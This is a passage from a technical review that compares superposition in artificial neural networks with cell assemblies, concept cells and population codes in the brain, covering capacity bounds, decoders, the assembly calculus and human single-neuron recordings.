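These calculations use the simplest possible reader, a projection followed by a threshold. A cleverer reader could manage with fewer dimensions. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a small number of measurements, gives the scale:

$$M > K \log\frac{N}{K},$$

leaving out a constant factor. With a million features and 50 active at once, the right-hand side is $50 \times \ln 20{,}000$, or about 495.

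A counting argument makes the formula plausible. Specifying which 50 features out of a million are active takes about 780 bits. Each measurement has limited precision and supplies only a few bits, so more bits require more measurements. The total number of features has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm. Doubling it to two million adds about 35 dimensions, whereas doubling the number of active features adds about 425. The omitted constant may be larger than 1, so 495 is only a rough estimate of the dimensions needed. Still, it suggests that a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions is not obviously too small for a million features.

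The guarantee has two further conditions. First, different sparse combinations of the directions must produce distinguishable patterns, which wide angles alone do not ensure. Three directions at 120 degrees are spread as widely as a plane allows but can still cancel out. Second, decoding requires knowing the directions in advance. Researchers who study a trained network do not know them, and finding them is a separate and harder problem.

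Klindt and colleagues propose compressed sensing as a common account of neural codes in brains and artificial networks. If a network represents a scene as the sum of its parts, and few parts are present at once, then sparse coding can in principle recover the parts. They tested whether representations add in this way in a vision transformer. The network's activations for a picture of an elephant, added to those for a picture of a pink ball, came close to its activations for a picture of both. Over ten further examples, the match was better than a baseline, whereas adding the pictures' pixels gave no such match. Ten examples with two objects each are weak evidence about sums of 50 features, the case that matters for capacity.

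### Why the decoder matters

Even two features in one dimension can be readable or unreadable, depending on the decoder. Let $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, independently of the other. Shi and colleagues work out how well different decoders recover $f_1$. Half the variance of $h$ comes from each feature, so the best linear decoder reaches an $R^2$ of only ½, however rare the features are. A ReLU decoder reads $f_1$ as the positive part of $h$ and $f_2$ as the negative part. It errs only when both features are active and cancel, which gives

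$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If each feature is active 1% of the time, that value is 0.99. A researcher who used a linear probe (a weighted sum fitted to predict a feature) on this dimension would conclude that it represented both features poorly.

The choice of decoder also changes how the required width grows. Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and colleagues that if a single linear readout must recover every possible combination of $K$ active features to within a fixed error, the width has to grow almost with the square of $K$. In the worst case, 50 active features all overlap with a given direction by 0.016 and with the same sign, so nothing cancels and the error is $50/64$, or 0.78, instead of 0.11. To keep $K/\sqrt{M}$ below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the layer needs about $K^2/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions, which is 10,000 for $K = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. This estimate assumes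 that the readout uses the feature directions themselves, but Garg and colleagues show that no other linear readout avoids the nearly quadratic growth, at least when few features are active relative to the total.

A ReLU readout has a similar gap between typical and worst-case inputs. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study features that are either on or off, and ask when $\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$ is positive for exactly the active ones. If the active features are a random selection, the formula can handle up to the order of $M/\log N$ of them, or about 300 in the running example. If it has to work for every selection, the limit drops to the order of $\sqrt{M}$, or 64, and reaching it requires directions with perfectly even overlaps. Both figures again leave out constants. Which limit applies to a language model depends on whether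 text tends to activate features that interfere with each other, and the features active in real text are certainly not a random selection.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) compares how much reconstruction error different codes can remove when features are independent. A linear decoder with overlapping directions removes no more error, in order of magnitude, than a code that gives $M$ features a dimension each and ignores the rest. Decoders that raise each reading to an odd power can do much better if features are extremely rare. With ten dimensions, cubing the readings can remove on the order of a hundred times as much error, provided that there are more than a thousand features and each is active in fewer than one in a thousand inputs.

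MLP neurons and the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder both have the form of a ReLU decoder. This form is one reason the autoencoder can fall short of the recovery that is possible in theory with compressed sensing.

### Storing features and computing with them

A layer also has to combine features into new ones, such as "a French recipe" from "written in French" and "a recipe". In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that this takes many more neurons than storing features. They consider networks that compute many such pairwise combinations at once, with both inputs and outputs in superposition and only a few inputs active at a time. Storing which of $N$ on-or-off features are active takes a number of neurons proportional to $\log N$, while computing $N$ features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{N \log N}$ neurons.

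The proof counts parameters. The same architecture, given suitable weights, must be able to output any list of $N$ combinations in any order. There are $N!$ orders, and specifying one of them for a million features takes about 18 million bits, which only the weights can hold. A network with a single square weight matrix and one bit per weight would need about 4,300 neurons, because $4{,}300^2$ is about 18 million. Therefore, $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. For 4,096 neurons that is between one and two million, ignoring constants, whereas the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit, using about $\sqrt{N}\log N$ neurons and making no errors.

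The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list in the family. Shi and colleagues point out that a network specialized for one list may need fewer neurons. They describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that makes every pairwise combination of features available at once. Each neuron receives input from a random subset of the features and has an offset of −1, so it stays silent unless at least two of its inputs are active. To check whether two particular features are both active, a readout averages the neurons that receive input from both. The groups of neurons used for different pairs overlap.

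Hänni and colleagues found that suitable random layers already make all pairwise combinations readable, so a probe could find a combination that the network never learned to compute or use. Their width estimates are far from practical. One grows as the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

Memory models in neuroscience have a related limit, since they also store patterns in connections. Gastaldi and colleagues define a network's load as the number of stored patterns divided by the number of connections each neuron receives. For one area of the human hippocampus, they estimate a load of at most 1, based on the 30,000 words a speaker knows and about 30,000 connections per neuron. A fully connected network of 10,000 neurons with a million assemblies would have a load of 100. A reader of the network's activity might still be able to tell that many assemblies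 apart, but the network might not be able to learn them all and complete each one from a part.

### How an assembly forms in the assembly calculus

The assemblies so far have been random sets chosen in advance. The assembly calculus, which Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a mathematical model of how a network could form assemblies. Each brain area has $n$ neurons, and any neuron has a synapse onto any other with a small probability $p$. At each time step, the $k$ neurons in an area with the largest total input fire and the rest stay silent. This rule, called the $k$-cap, stands in for inhibition.

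The basic operation is projection, in which a stimulus in one area creates an assembly in another. *The Architecture of a Biologically Plausible Language Organ* (Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou, 2023) describes the process. The numbers below assume ten million neurons per area, 10,000 of them firing at a time, and a connection probability of 0.001. Dabagia, Papadimitriou and Vempala consider these values realistic for the brain in *Assemblies of Neurons Learn to Classify Well-Separated Distributions* (2021).

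1. **Stimulus.** A fixed set of 10,000 neurons in the first area fires at every step. A typical neuron in the second area receives synapses from 10 of them, but the number varies by chance.
2. **First cap.** The 10,000 neurons with the most input fire. These are the top 0.1%, which happen to receive synapses from about 21 or more of the stimulus neurons.
3. **Recurrent input.** At the next step, the stimulus fires again and so do the first winners, which have random synapses onto other neurons in their own area. The ranking changes, and newcomers displace some of the winners.
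4. **Strengthening.** Whenever one neuron fires and a neuron it connects to fires at the next step, the model multiplies the strength of that synapse by $1+\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a winner with 21 inputs from the stimulus receives 23.1 units from them next time instead of 21.
5. **Convergence.** Earlier winners have a growing advantage, so fewer and fewer newcomers get in and the set of winners settles. Without strengthening ($\beta = 0$), it doesn't settle.

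The result is an assembly in Hebb's sense. The stimulus now reliably activates the whole set, and so does activity in any reasonably large part of it, an effect called pattern completion. The random wiring determines which neurons join the assembly, and learning strengthens the connections between them.

Dabagia and colleagues extended the convergence proof to stimuli that vary. Each class of stimuli has a core set of neurons, and each core neuron fires with probability $r$ in any one example. They prove that newcomers stop appearing after a number of examples proportional to $\log k$, and that a new example then fails to activate at most a fraction $e^{-kpr}$ of the assembly. With the values above and $r = 0.9$, that limit is about 0.01%. The proof requires the plasticity $\beta$ to be at least about 0.84 in this example, far above the intended 0.1, so the theorem does not cover the realistic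 case. This condition is probably stricter than necessary, because their simulations succeeded with $\beta = 0.1$ in an area of 1,000 neurons.

*Random Projection in the Brain and Computation with Assemblies of Neurons* (Papadimitriou and Vempala, 2019) lists a second operation, association, alongside projection. *Beyond Deep Learning* (Adelson, Sethu and Dang, 2026) describes association as repeated co-activation that strengthens shared connections. It should make two assemblies overlap more because of the cap. When the stimuli for both assemblies arrive together, only $k$ neurons in the area can fire, and those that receive strong input from both stimuli have the best chance. Their synapses from both stimuli then strengthen, so each stimulus alone is more likely to activate them later, and overlap in this model comes to reflect which stimuli occurred together.

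Adelson and colleagues warn that plain Hebbian strengthening can also make assemblies merge over time. In their speech recognition system, they added a rule that weakens a synapse when the receiving neuron fires but the sending one did not. They also gave each speech sound or command its own area, so that assemblies for different classes did not have to share neurons. The system recognized 47.5% of speech sounds. It is still unclear whether a single area can keep a large vocabulary of assemblies distinct.

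The cap also limits any comparison with transformers. Since exactly $k$ neurons fire in an area at each step, an area can fully activate only one assembly at a time. The calculation with 50 active assemblies describes a state that never occurs in this model. The superposition hypothesis, by contrast, assumes that many features are active at the same position.

### Overlap as association and overlap as noise

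Gastaldi and colleagues asked how much overlap an association needs and how much a memory network can tolerate. They modeled an attractor network, in which each stored pattern is a stable state and nearby activity moves toward it. When two patterns share a fraction $c$ of their neurons and the first is active, the neurons that belong only to the second receive input in proportion to $c$. If that input exceeds their firing threshold, the second pattern becomes active without any stimulus of its own. With the threshold at 25% of the input from a fully active pattern, the network could not recall one concept without the other once the overlap exceeded about 25%. The limit was 22% for neurons whose firing rate rises more gradually with input. The limit hardly changed when the network stored many other patterns.

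Recalling two patterns together can also require a minimum overlap. When Gastaldi and colleagues added inhibition that grows with total activity and changed the threshold settings, two patterns with only chance overlap could no longer be active together. Once the overlap reached 5%, the network could recall them separately or together, and at 50% they merged. In a further version, rhythmic inhibition and fatigue of recently active neurons made the network activate patterns one after another. Patterns that each used 0.2% of the neurons formed such chains when they shared 20% of their neurons, but not when they overlapped only by chance.

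The range from 5% to 50% comes from one set of parameters. With weaker inhibition, the lower limit falls to chance level, so the model does not predict any particular overlap in the brain. It does show that an overlap of a few percent, the amount researchers have estimated for related concepts in people, could link those concepts without merging them. *Formation and retrieval of cell assemblies*, a more detailed simulation of the mouse hippocampus, also used an overlap of 5%, but partly because of Gastaldi and colleagues' result, so it is not independent support.

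The overlap between pairs of patterns also does not determine how many concepts each neuron takes part in. Gastaldi and colleagues tried three ways of building groups of related patterns in a population of 100,000 neurons, with 200 neurons per pattern and 8 shared by each pair. By chance, two such patterns would share 0.4 neurons. Two of the methods built the related patterns from a common parent pattern. Only the third, which did not, matched the number of concepts to which 4,066 recorded human neurons responded. Similarly, in a transformer, the cosines between pairs of features do not determine how many features a given MLP neuron takes part in.

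In the standard toy models of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, the features are independent, so one feature's activity carries no information about the others and overlap only introduces error.

This changes when features are correlated, as in the word autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues. Its estimate for word $i$ is

$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big).$$

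If the sum tends to be large when $f_i$ is active, it supplies part of the signal, and the first term can be smaller. For example, the directions for the months of the year form a circle in the trained network because neighboring months tend to appear in the same passages. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" lie near the months they go with. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" cancel.

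An argument about weight size explains when networks learn this solution. Storing each feature as a direction of length 1 and filtering out the errors requires squared weights that add up to about $N$, the number of features. If $M$ dimensions capture nearly all the variation in the features because they vary together, a network can instead project onto those dimensions with squared weights that add up to $M$. Tight compression and penalties on large weights both favor projection. Prieto and colleagues saw the switch in a small test with 12 features correlated in a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network reproduced the circle. With six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to separate them. With twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension.

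In both Prieto and colleagues' network and Gastaldi and colleagues' model, things that occur together have overlapping representations, but the overlap has different effects. In a single feed-forward readout, an overlap of 0.2 adds 0.2 of one feature's strength to the reading of another, and an offset can remove this leak. An attractor network feeds the leaked activity back into itself, so the second pattern either stays almost silent or becomes fully active. Two feature directions with a cosine of 0.2 therefore form an association in the memory-model sense only if something later in the network turns the leak into a full response. Attention can retrieve stored patterns in a similar way, but it works across token positions rather than among the neurons of one layer.

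### A trained network that uses codewords

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a small network whose solution looks more like a set of assemblies than a set of arbitrary directions. The network receives 100 features, each active 2% of the time with a value between −1 and 1, and must output the ReLU of every feature using only 50 neurons.

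Braun and colleagues trained a network on an earlier version of this task. It beat the simple strategy of computing 50 features and ignoring the rest, which they took as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the advantage was a side effect of the design, which mixed the features linearly in the target. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing. When they trained the network on the usual squared error, it computed half the features perfectly and ignored the others. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, it computed all 100 features about equally well. Every exponent they tried above 2 had the same effect.

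The weights into the neurons fell into two groups. Most were about −0.02, and a minority were about 0.34. The positive weights give each feature a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that fire when the feature is positive. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features, so every neuron is polysemantic. By the formula for assemblies, two random codewords of 5.5 neurons out of 50 would share $5.5^2/50$, or about 0.6 neurons, on average.

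Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the codeword identifies the feature. They placed the activations that one feature produces in its own neurons onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. For every pair they tried, the network's largest output was then the second feature. The result depends on which neurons are active rather than their exact values. The output weights nearly invert the input weights, so the network reads each feature from roughly the neurons that encode it. The network also makes its outputs somewhat too small, which limits the leak into the many inactive features that share neurons with the active one.

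They then rebuilt the network from the list of codewords and three numbers: one weight for members, one for non-members and a scale for the output. Its error was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for a network that handles only half the features. Codewords they designed themselves worked equally well if the overlaps were small and even. Random codewords without this adjustment produced errors up to 1.9 times that of the trained network. The features in this task are independent, so overlap only adds noise, and the best code minimizes it.

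These codewords resemble assemblies in that their members fire together, the sets are small and overlapping, and the information lies in which neurons are active. But neurons within an MLP layer have no connections to each other, so activating three members of a codeword would not activate the rest. The Arabic-script direction in Bricken and colleagues' model, which had large negative weights, was not a codeword of this kind.

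It is unclear how often larger networks learn such a solution. The result in this experiment depended on which of two losses was used, and language models are trained on neither. The task also matters, since *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy model that computes pairwise combinations. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites separate work in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturbed the activations of large language models and found evidence that later computation corrects errors in specific features. Such correction would serve part of the function of pattern completion by restoring a feature from a damaged version, without any connections among the neurons of a layer.

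## Recordings: how brain neurons share the work of coding

The calculations so far took the size and overlap of assemblies as given. For human concepts, estimates of both come from recordings in people with epilepsy. When drugs fail to control their seizures, surgeons may implant electrodes for a week or two to find where the seizures begin. Thin wires at the electrode tips also pick up the spikes of nearby neurons, and researchers can show the patients pictures on a laptop while they wait.

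### Concept cells

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings of 993 units in the medial temporal lobes of eight patients. About a third were single neurons. The rest were multi-units, which combine the spikes of several cells that sorting could not separate. Of all the units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to 2.8% of the roughly 90 pictures in a session. Fifty-one of them responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

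One multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response matched what the patient thought the picture showed.

That study showed each picture six times, too few to tell whether a cell responds equally to every picture of a person. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) showed each picture 30 times and found 35 responsive units in six patients. For 28 of those units, a decoder could not tell apart the pictures that made the unit fire. Most units either fired close to their maximum or stayed at baseline, whereas neurons in visual cortex usually give graded responses. Treating a concept as a set of neurons that are either on or off, as the memory models do, is therefore a fair approximation in the hippocampal formation.

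A "grandmother cell" is a neuron that responds to exactly one concept. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think they had found any, because some units responded to two different people. Also, if each cell responded to only one concept, they would have needed extraordinary luck to find a picture that activated it within half an hour.

### How many neurons a concept has, and how many it shares

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues used this argument to estimate what fraction of the concepts a person knows each neuron responds to. They assumed that the fraction is the same for every neuron and calculated which values would make the observed responses likely. Data from 1,425 units in 11 patients gave an average estimate of 0.54% under a strict definition of a response and 1.2% under a looser one. If the medial temporal lobe has about a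 billion neurons, an estimate of 0.54% means that about five million neurons respond to each concept. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of them. The most likely value under the strict definition was lower, at 0.23%, or a little over two million neurons per concept. A 2014 review by Rey, Ison and colleagues, *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, cites the same analysis for a figure below one million, which is less than Waydo and colleagues reported.

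They regarded their numbers as upper bounds, because the pictures showed people and places familiar to the patients and because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent. The assumption that all neurons are equally selective fits the data imperfectly. At 0.54%, a typical session should have contained 15.9 responsive units, but the average was 7.9. The number of pictures that made some unit respond was about as predicted (16.4 against 17.9). Because half the expected number of units responded to nearly the expected number of pictures, the data suggest that a minority of neurons respond often and most respond very rarely. Magyar and Collins propose a model of this kind in *Two-population model for medial temporal lobe neurons*, in which the vast majority of neurons are almost silent.

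In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) measured how many neurons two concepts share. They analysed 550 responsive units from 49 patients, and scored the association between two people or places by how often their names appeared on the same web pages. For 12 patients they also had personal ratings, which mostly agreed with the web scores. A unit that responded to one picture also responded to a strongly associated one about 4% of the time, and to a weakly associated one about 1% or less. The table compares these figures with those of Rey and colleagues (2020) for different presentations of the same person.

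| A unit that responds to pictures of a person also responds to | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Another picture of that person | 78% | Rey and colleagues, 2020 |
| The person's spoken name | 45% | Rey and colleagues, 2020 |
| The person's written name | 38% | Rey and colleagues, 2020 |
| A strongly associated person or place | About 4% | De Falco and colleagues |
| A weakly associated person or place | About 1% or less | De Falco and colleagues |

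With five million neurons per concept, 4% would be 200,000 shared neurons. If assemblies were random sets, a neuron that responded to one concept would have a 0.54% chance of responding to any other. Unrelated concepts overlap by about that much, and associated concepts overlap several times more. In Gastaldi and colleagues' model, an overlap of this size can link two memories without merging them.

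De Falco and colleagues' conclusion that when a neuron responds to several concepts, these are typically related holds for the pictures they used, but probably not for everything a person knows. Suppose someone knows 20,000 concepts, each with 50 close associates. A neuron that responds to one concept would then respond to about two of its associates (4% of 50) and to more than a hundred other concepts (0.54% of 19,950). Even if the 0.54% rate were really ten times lower, the unrelated concepts would outnumber the associates by about five to one. A concept cell could therefore be as polysemantic as many MLP neurons, and a session with 100 pictures would rarely reveal it.

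Researchers also dispute whether association explains the extra overlap. Cao and colleagues (2025) described "feature neurons" in the same region that respond to faces with similar visual features. On that account, a neuron may fire for two actors because they look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, object that this study showed each picture only once, used a weak criterion for a response, and found responses only after 438 milliseconds, which they consider too late to reflect visual perception. Quian Quiroga led the 2005 study and so has a stake in the dispute. De Falco and colleagues had found that visual similarity explained their result less well than association, but they compared the images' pixels, which would miss a resemblance between two faces in different poses. Some neurons are hard to explain by visual similarity,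 such as one in Arruda and Quian Quiroga's review that responded to the inside and outside of an airplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*

### The same person in different contexts

In rodents, neurons in the hippocampus often change their responses when the surroundings change. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in people in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*. Nine patients learned two stories about each of two people or places, such as one in which the narrator meets Jackie Chan at the Iguazu Falls at Christmas. Of 737 units, 33 responded differently to the two people or places while the patients learned the stories. Only one of these 33 also responded differently to the two stories about the person or place it responded to more strongly. None of the other 704 units distinguished the stories. A decoder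 that used all the units in a session identified the person or place 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time, where chance was 50% for both.

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, did find neurons that respond to context. Their 16 patients read a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", and then compared two pictures to answer it. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 distinguished the pictures, but that number is inflated because the pictures were chosen from those already known to make some neuron fire. By another measure, 200 of the 3,109 distinguished the questions, and 73 neurons were in both groups. Only 50 responded to a particular combination of picture and question, such as a train when the question was which image is brighter, though chance would produce about three. The two studies may disagree about context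 because the question changed what the patients had to do with a picture, while the stories in the other study gave patients only a setting to remember.

The separate populations can still form a joint memory by firing together. After the patients repeatedly saw pictures with questions, firing in picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which borders the hippocampus, predicted firing in the hippocampus's question neurons tens of milliseconds later.

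A task can also make a concept cell fire when its concept is not in the picture. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) found that 33 of 61 concept cells also responded, after a delay, to other pictures that the patient had to compare with the cell's preferred concept. A list of the pictures that activate a cell can therefore mix what the cell represents with what the patient was thinking about.

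### Linear and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Neurons that respond to both the task and the object shown have mixed selectivity, and they can combine the two linearly or nonlinearly. Let $a$ be 1 for one task and 0 for another, and let $b$ be 1 for one object and 0 for another. A neuron mixes them linearly if its firing rate is a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$, so changing the object changes the rate by the same amount in both tasks. It mixes them nonlinearly if the effect of the object depends on the task. The simplest nonlinear neuron computes $ab$, so it fires only when both are 1.

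| Task $a$ | Object $b$ | Linear neuron, $a+b$ | Nonlinear neuron, $ab$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the two variables is 1. An animal has to compute it if, for example, the correct response to each object reverses when the task changes. If the neurons mix the variables only linearly, a linear reader computes $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$. Its outputs for the first and last rows add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, and so do its outputs for the two middle rows. XOR requires both middle outputs to be above a threshold and the other two below it, which would make the sums different, so no choice of weights works. With the nonlinear neuron added, the reader can compute $(a+b) - 2ab$, which equals XOR.

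Each row is a point in the space of firing rates. If all neurons mix linearly, the four points are the corners of a parallelogram and span two dimensions, however many neurons there are. The nonlinear neuron moves one corner out of the plane, so the points span three dimensions. A linear readout can then separate any group of the four from the rest.

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, tested this idea on recordings of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two of four objects in sequence and later had to either recognize the sequence or reproduce it. Twelve sequences and two tasks gave 24 conditions, so the neural activity could have at most 24 dimensions. Its estimated dimensionality was close to this maximum on correct trials and fell on error trials. The objects could still be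 decoded on error trials, so the monkeys' mistakes coincided with a loss of nonlinear mixing rather than a loss of the memory. When Rigotti and colleagues removed each neuron's average preference for one of the tasks from the data, the task could still be decoded from how the neurons responded to combinations of task and objects.

High dimensionality can make generalization harder. When the points form a parallelogram, a decoder trained to tell the tasks apart with one object also works with the other, because changing the object shifts both points equally. Nonlinear mixing can destroy this generalization. In Bausch and colleagues' 2026 study, the patients' neural activity was closer to a parallelogram. Few neurons responded to specific combinations of picture and question, and decoders trained to identify the question with some pictures also worked with others. This does not conflict with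 the monkey results, because the monkeys had trained extensively on a fixed set of conditions and their recordings came from a different brain region.

Mixed selectivity and superposition both produce neurons that respond to several things, so they are easy to confuse. Superposition packs many features into fewer dimensions, whereas nonlinear mixing in Rigotti and colleagues' monkeys spread a few task variables over more dimensions than linear mixing would use. Linear mixing can also occur without superposition, as the rotated code described earlier shows.

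An MLP neuron can mix two inputs nonlinearly in one step, because $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ equals $ab$ when both are 0 or 1. One can then describe the layer as having three features: $a$, $b$ and their combination. Whether these are in superposition also depends on the angles between their directions.

### How many dimensions a population uses

The monkey experiment could find at most 24 dimensions because it had 24 conditions. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) showed awake mice 2,800 natural images, each of them twice, while imaging about 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. They then computed principal components and kept only the variance that was the same in both presentations, which removes most of the noise.

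The variance along the $n$-th component fell off as a power law,

$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ slightly above 1. With an exponent of exactly 1, the first ten components would hold about 39% of the variance of the first thousand, components 11 to 100 about 30%, and components 101 to 1,000 another 31%. There is no point after which the remaining components can be ignored. This rules out a code with only a few variables, and also one made of a few hundred equally strong, independent units, which would give a flat spectrum followed by a sharp drop.

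Stringer and colleagues explain the exponent by smoothness. They proved that for stimuli that vary along $d$ dimensions, $\alpha$ must exceed $1 + 2/d$, or tiny changes in the stimulus would cause disproportionately large changes in the response. Natural images vary in so many ways that this lower limit is close to 1. For stimuli with fewer dimensions the limit is higher, and the measured spectra were steeper, as predicted. Visual cortex seems to use about as many dimensions as it can while still responding similarly to similar images.

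A power law does not show whether the code consists of sparse, discrete units. Suppose a population represents many independent features along orthogonal directions, and the variance of the $n$-th feature is proportional to $1/n$. The spectrum is then a power law whether each feature is on in 1% of images or varies continuously across all images, because principal components depend only on variances and correlations. Telling these cases apart requires the higher-order statistics that sparse coding methods use, such as how often a feature is exactly zero.

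Researchers have found still more dimensions in larger recordings. Manley, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons*, found that the number of reliable dimensions grew with the number of neurons recorded, without levelling off. Half the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the mouse's behavior, while most of the others had no known link to behavior or a stimulus. The dimensionality that researchers report for a brain area therefore depends partly on how many neurons they recorded.

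None of this is evidence for superposition in the brain. The mouse experiment would not have been able to show more features than neurons even if the cortex had them, because responses to 2,800 images can span at most 2,800 dimensions, well below the number of neurons.

### Neurons whose selectivity depends on the assembly

All the studies above give each neuron one set of preferences, based on all its spikes. Londei and colleagues argue that this hides part of what a neuron does. They analysed recordings from the frontal cortex of two macaques that judged which of two stimuli had lasted longer or appeared farther from a reference point. The monkeys then reached left or right to choose the red or the blue target. An algorithm searched for neurons that fired together, or in a fixed sequence, more often than chance. About a quarter of all simultaneously recorded pairs met this criterion.

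For each neuron, Londei and colleagues separated the spikes that coincided with a particular assembly's activation from the rest. One neuron showed no preference for color or direction when they counted all its spikes, but its spikes in one assembly distinguished the colors and those in another distinguished the directions. Of the neurons that belonged to two assemblies and were unselective overall, about 20% were selective for color or direction in at least one of the two.

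Similarly, in the background section's sparse code, neuron 6 stands for a dog when it fires with neuron 4 and for a car when it fires with neuron 2. If cortex works like this, no fixed label can describe a neuron, and the assembly is a better unit of analysis.

The method can also produce the effect when the neurons are not coordinated. Suppose neuron A fires in 20% of time bins whichever way the monkey reaches, while neuron B fires in 30% of bins before a left reach and 10% before a right one. If their firing is independent, both fire in 6% of bins before left reaches and 2% before right ones. Counting only the spikes that coincide with B's makes A look three times as active before left reaches, although A's firing carries no information about direction. These accidental coincidences remain in the count even if a test shows that the pair fires together more often than chance predicts.

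The same concern applies to Londei and colleagues' finding that neurons switch assemblies when the monkey turns a remembered goal into an action. At that moment, 7.5% of the 517 neurons in two or more assemblies became less active in one and more active in another, compared with under 1% in two control periods. In the example they describe in detail, one of the neuron's partners was active only before the signal to move and the other only after it, so the partners' own activity could explain the switch.

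Changes in coordination itself are stronger evidence. Londei and colleagues found 248 pairs that they had recorded in both tasks and that formed an assembly in at least one. Of these pairs, 42% formed an assembly in only one task. Sakurai and colleagues review earlier recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex in which some correlations between neurons also appeared or disappeared depending on the memory task.

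A reader in the brain might well respond only to coincident spikes, and then it would not matter that A inherits its preference from B. But the information would then belong to the pair rather than to A. The coincidences would also have to fall within the reader's integration window, which Buzsáki puts at 10 to 30 milliseconds for cortical readers. The two assemblies in the color and direction example had much longer time bins, of 100 and 80 milliseconds.

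At each token position, an MLP neuron has a single activation rather than separate spikes that could be divided among assemblies. Every downstream component receives that activation through fixed weights. The neuron's label can still depend on context in a weaker sense, because the same activation may mean different things when different neurons are active alongside it.

### Rings and other curved codes

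Some variables fit neither a set of neurons nor a single direction. The direction in which an animal's head points, $\theta$, is an example. The simplest code for it uses two dimensions,

$$h = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta),$$

so that all possible directions form a ring. Reading only the first dimension gives $\cos\theta$, which is the same for 30 degrees to the left and 30 degrees to the right. Dividing the neurons into assemblies does not work well either. As the head turns, the group of active neurons changes gradually, and there is no natural boundary where one assembly ends and the next begins.

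In *The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit* (2019), Chaudhuri, Gerçek and colleagues found such a ring in the activity of head-direction cells in the mouse thalamus, without using data on which way the head was pointing. The activity stayed on the ring during REM sleep, when the head was still. This suggests that the brain's own connections maintain the ring, since the senses could not have supplied it.

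The joint activity of grid cells has a more complicated shape. Each cell fires at locations that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Cells with the same spacing form a module, and their joint activity repeats as the animal moves in either of two directions. Two repeating variables together make a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded many hundreds of grid cells in rats and found that the activity of single modules lay on a torus, both while the rats ran and while they slept.

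Language models also contain rings. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it cannot be split into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. They looked for such features by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, and found that the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles. Finding the day two days after Monday then means rotating two sevenths of a turn around the circle of days. When they changed the position on the circle in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models' answers to such questions changed accordingly.

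The intervention matters because a ring can form without any such calculation, as the circle of months did in Prieto and colleagues' small autoencoder.

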